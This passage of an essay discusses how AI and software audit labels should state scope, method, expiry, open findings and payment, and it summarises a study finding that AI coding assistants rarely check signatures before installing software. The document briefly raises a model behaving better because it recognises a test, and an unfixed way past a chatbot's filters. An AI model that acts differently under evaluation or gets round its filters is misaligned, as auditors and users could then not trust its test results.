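The scale is useful because it grades the auditors' work, which labels usually leave out. A reader who knows the table can tell from "level 1" that the auditors took the company's word for a lot. But the number is easy to misread as a safety rating. Auditors might conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, or find nothing wrong at level 1, so a label should never give the level without the finding.

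Readers may also misread a middle grade. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated a product with the middle grade like one with no label. If readers see "level 2 of 4" the same way, a developer that paid over a million dollars for the most thorough audit available would earn no more trust than one that had no audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose these names without testing how the public understands them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised comparison of eight versions of a research summary about an invented tinnitus drug, each describing the uncertainty in the evidence differently, with 2,099 members of the German public. An auditor could compare "limited assurance", "level 1" and a plain sentence in the same way, asking readers how likely it is that the auditors missed something serious.

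### A badge, a grade, a sentence or a report

Suppose auditors spend three weeks testing whether a chatbot's filters stop it from helping hackers, and one weakness they find remains unfixed. The developer could announce this in four ways.

A badge with only the word "audited" takes up the least space and gives readers the least information. It is also the easiest label for a careless developer to match, since anyone with any kind of audit can use the word.

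A grade helps people compare products as long as the issuer can measure what it grades. *Bridging the Communication Gap* reports interviews with 16 practitioners who saw prototype labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels, with grades for qualities such as an image classifier's accuracy and energy use. One interviewee compared the label to shopping for a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Another liked that it helped him "land on a decision immediately". Deciding that quickly is fine for electricity use, which anyone with a meter can check, but risky for safety, because no equivalent meter exists and the grade may have little evidence behind it.

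A label could state the scope of the audit in one sentence, such as "Auditors spent three weeks testing this chatbot's filters against requests for help with hacking, and one weakness has not been fixed." A parent choosing a homework helper could see within about five seconds that the audit covered something else. Sentences are harder to compare than grades, though, and a developer can choose flattering words unless the auditor writes the sentence.

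Linking to a full report helps experts and lets others catch a misleading summary. But it doesn't help people who see a misleading badge and never open the report, as with Balancer's audit reports.

A sentence that includes the assurance level, if there is one, and links to the report is the best choice for the part of the label that everyone sees. This is consistent with the interviews, in which some people wanted simplicity and others wanted more detail, and with the researchers' recommendation of interactive labels that suit different readers.

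### Two labels rewritten

The first example is a cryptographic library whose developers advertise it as "formally verified". The library and its details are invented, but they resemble real cases. A better label would be:

> We have proved that the portable ML-KEM code in release 2.3 matches its specification. The other 70% of this library has no proof.

(ML-KEM is the key-agreement method from the libcrux dispute.) The second example is an invented chatbot, Model A, that its developer calls "independently audited for safety". Its label could become:

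> Outside testers spent three weeks trying to get the June version to help with cyberattacks. One serious problem is unresolved. They did not test medical or legal advice.

A reader who clicks on either sentence would then find all six parts of the claim, followed by three additions:

| Part | Library | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The portable ML-KEM code. No proof covers the faster versions for particular processors, or the code that calls them. | The model, with its filters on and off. Nobody tested the agent that can make payments. |
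| Property | For every input, the code gives the result that the specification requires. We haven't proved that it leaks nothing through timing. | The testers found no evidence that the model can reliably carry out new kinds of cyberattack. |
| Method | A computer-checked proof. The checker ran in full, with no steps skipped. | Four people sent 6,000 requests over three weeks (assurance level 1, limited). They couldn't see inside the model. |
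| Version and date | Release 2.3, 3 March 2026 | Version of 2 June 2026 |
| Assumptions | Our specification matches the published standard. The compiler and the proof checker work correctly. | Our account of the model's training is accurate. The model didn't behave better because it recognised a test. |
| Issuer | Our own engineers wrote the proof. An outside expert compared the specification with the standard. | Northfield Testing, which wrote this entry. We could remove confidential details but not findings. |
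| Expiry | Any change to this code, or 3 March 2028 | Any change to the model, its filters or its tools, or 2 December 2026 |
| Open findings | None in the proved code, two bugs elsewhere | One way past the filters, reported on 20 June. Details will follow after the repair. |
| Payment | We paid for the proof and the outside check. | We paid $400,000, whatever the result. We commissioned no other safety audit this year. |

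The old labels would have reassured both a programmer whose product will run on laptops and a hospital. The programmer can now see that the library will probably use one of the faster versions, which nobody has formally verified, and the hospital can see that the testers never looked at medical advice.

### Expiry, open findings and payment

Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The labels above do this for changes to the code or model, but they also need an expiry date, because new knowledge can make a finding outdated even if the software stays the same. Balancer's old contracts, for example, became riskier as thieves learned to exploit rounding errors. A lapsed label should be publicly marked as lapsed,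 since customers learn nothing when a badge quietly disappears.

A label should state how many audit findings are still open, how severe each one is, and when it was opened. An entry such as "One serious problem, open since June" lets readers judge how the developer handles bad news, and it needn't help attackers if the details stay private until the problem is fixed. The auditor should set the severity, because the developer has a reason to understate it.

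Knowing who paid for an audit is less informative than it looks, because the company under audit nearly always pays. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties at every level and, from level 3, payment from someone other than the company. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, for example by hiring several and publishing only the best report.

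Suppose that half of all models have a serious flaw, that each auditor independently has a 60% chance of finding it, and that a model without the flaw always gets a clean report. If a developer hires one auditor, a flawed model gets a clean report 40% of the time, so about 29% of models with clean reports have the flaw. If a developer hires three auditors and publishes a clean report if any of them gives one, a flawed model gets a clean report 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so about 44% of models with clean reports have the flaw. Readers would see the same report in both cases. Adding the line "we commissioned no other safety audit this year" to the label rules out the second case, if the line is true.

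### Will anyone read a longer label?

Most people won't read the whole table, so the sentence at the top has to be accurate on its own. It isn't much longer than a slogan, and the drug trial suggests that short explanations can change choices.

People may also understand more detail than designers expect when it comes in a fixed layout. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report that most consumers understand the one-page summary they developed of a drug's benefits and harms, and make better decisions with it. They have an interest in their own design, but their evidence includes national randomised trials. If AI labels had a standard layout, someone who had read one could find the expiry date on the next without reading the rest.

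Details on a label help even people who skip them if someone else checks them against the facts, as the FTC did with IntelliVision's claims. Nobody can check "audited for safety" this way because it is too vague to be clearly false.

### Do stated limits punish honest developers?

An honest developer who writes "the other 70% has no proof" may lose customers to a rival who just writes "formally verified". Ventura and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the warning did not reliably lower people's general trust in the system. But their participants weren't choosing between a product with a warning and one without, so the experiment didn't test whether a warning drives customers to a rival.

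In theory, competition should push sellers to publish details about their products. Suppose an informed buyer would pay $90 for one product, $50 for another and $10 for a third. If buyers assume that a product without details is average, they will pay $50 for it. The $90 seller then gains by publishing details, but the other two do not. Buyers who notice this should lower their offer for a product without details to $30, the average of the remaining two. The $50 seller then gains by publishing too, and only the $10 seller stays silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on buyers becoming suspicious of sellers who publish nothing.

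Pfeuffer's participants weren't suspicious of unlabelled products, which they rated like middling ones. If buyers in general react like this, unravelling stops after the first step. A developer with excellent results should publish them, but one with mixed results gains nothing by doing so. Erlei and colleagues also note that sellers often publish selectively or hide bad news in complicated language. They add that compulsory nutrition labels have revealed unfavourable facts that sellers had left off voluntary ones.

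Until a law requires a standard AI label, auditors could partly standardize labels through their contracts. An auditor could let clients use its name only alongside a sentence the auditor wrote that lists open findings and the expiry date. Because the rule would apply to all its clients, honest ones would no longer be at a disadvantage to the others. Developers could still switch to a laxer auditor, so the rule would work best if several large auditors adopted it together.

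### How to read a label

Most labels in use today are still short and vague, so readers have to do some of the work themselves:

1. Name the failure that would hurt you, such as losing your savings or getting a wrong dose.
2. Write down the six parts of the label's claim, using only what the issuer itself has published. Then look for the expiry date, open findings and payment.
3. Treat a missing part as unclaimed. If there is no version, assume that the check was on an older one. If there is no property, assume that nobody checked the failure you named.
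4. Compare the version with the one you will use, and look in the issuer's own register to confirm that the label is still valid.
5. Rely on the label only for what is left. If nothing left concerns your failure, decide as you would without the label.

Treating a part of a label as unclaimed doesn't mean treating it as false. An auditor may have tested the latest version and forgotten to mention it, and an email to the issuer might settle the matter. But a reader who assumes the best without asking is relying on a guess that the auditor has not vouched for.

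Suppose a clinic wants to let patients ask Model A about their medicines, and its main worry is a wrong dose. The original label, "independently audited for safety", named no property, so under step 3 the clinic should assume that nobody tested the model's answers about doses. The rewritten label confirms this. The audit is still a reason to think that the developer takes some risks seriously, but not a reason to let the model answer questions about doses.

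The clinic could run its own test with 200 typical questions and have a pharmacist mark the answers. If all 200 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a model with that rate would get all 200 right about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). At 1,000 questions a month, that would mean 15 wrong answers. The clinic might then let the model explain how to store medicines and have a nurse check every answer that contains a dose.

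The same procedure sometimes justifies relying on a label more. Suppose a programmer writes software for a small device that can run only the portable ML-KEM code. The proof covers exactly the code the device will use, so the programmer can focus on testing the code around it.

### When the reader is an AI assistant

AI coding assistants now choose and install software for people, so they are readers of labels too. They could be better at it than people, because a program doesn't get bored and can compare versions and dates instantly. Shan (2026, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*) tested whether they look at labels at all.

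Shan added trust signals to copies of six real research programs. These were files that help a user find out where software comes from, such as a digital signature on a release, a signed record of how it was built, a list of its components, or a statement of the project's official channels. Some signatures came from the wrong issuer, as they might after an attacker took over a project. The assistants then had to install the software on an isolated computer, and Shan scored their actions from the computer's logs.

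The assistants opened a trust signal before installing in 8 of the 1,344 trials that had one (0.6%). The 384 trials with unmodified copies had no signal to open, and none counted as a check. The difference could easily be due to chance. An assistant that behaved like this would have about a 45% chance of opening at least one signal in 100 installations.

The assistants did no more than open files. None ran a command to verify a signature in any trial, so none could discover that some signatures came from the wrong issuer. This is like seeing a seal on a website without asking the issuer whether it is genuine.

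A more capable model did not do better. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the test at about $1 per trial, opened nothing in 50 trials. All eight cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, at about 10 cents per trial. Requiring approval before each command did not help either, but a script granted every request, so the test doesn't show what a cautious human supervisor would have done.

Shan asked the assistants to install the software. An explicit instruction to verify the signature first might have changed the result. The isolated computers also had no internet connection, so the assistants couldn't look anything up. But people who ask an assistant to install a program rarely mention signatures, so the result is probably a fair guide to ordinary use.

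Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the checking. It could block the installation of any release whose signature doesn't match the project's published key, regardless of the model's output. If labels had a standard format, it could also reject those that had expired or belonged to another version. This would automate much of step 4 of the procedure above. It would not catch a serious bug in a program with a genuine, current signature, because a signature only identifies who released a file.
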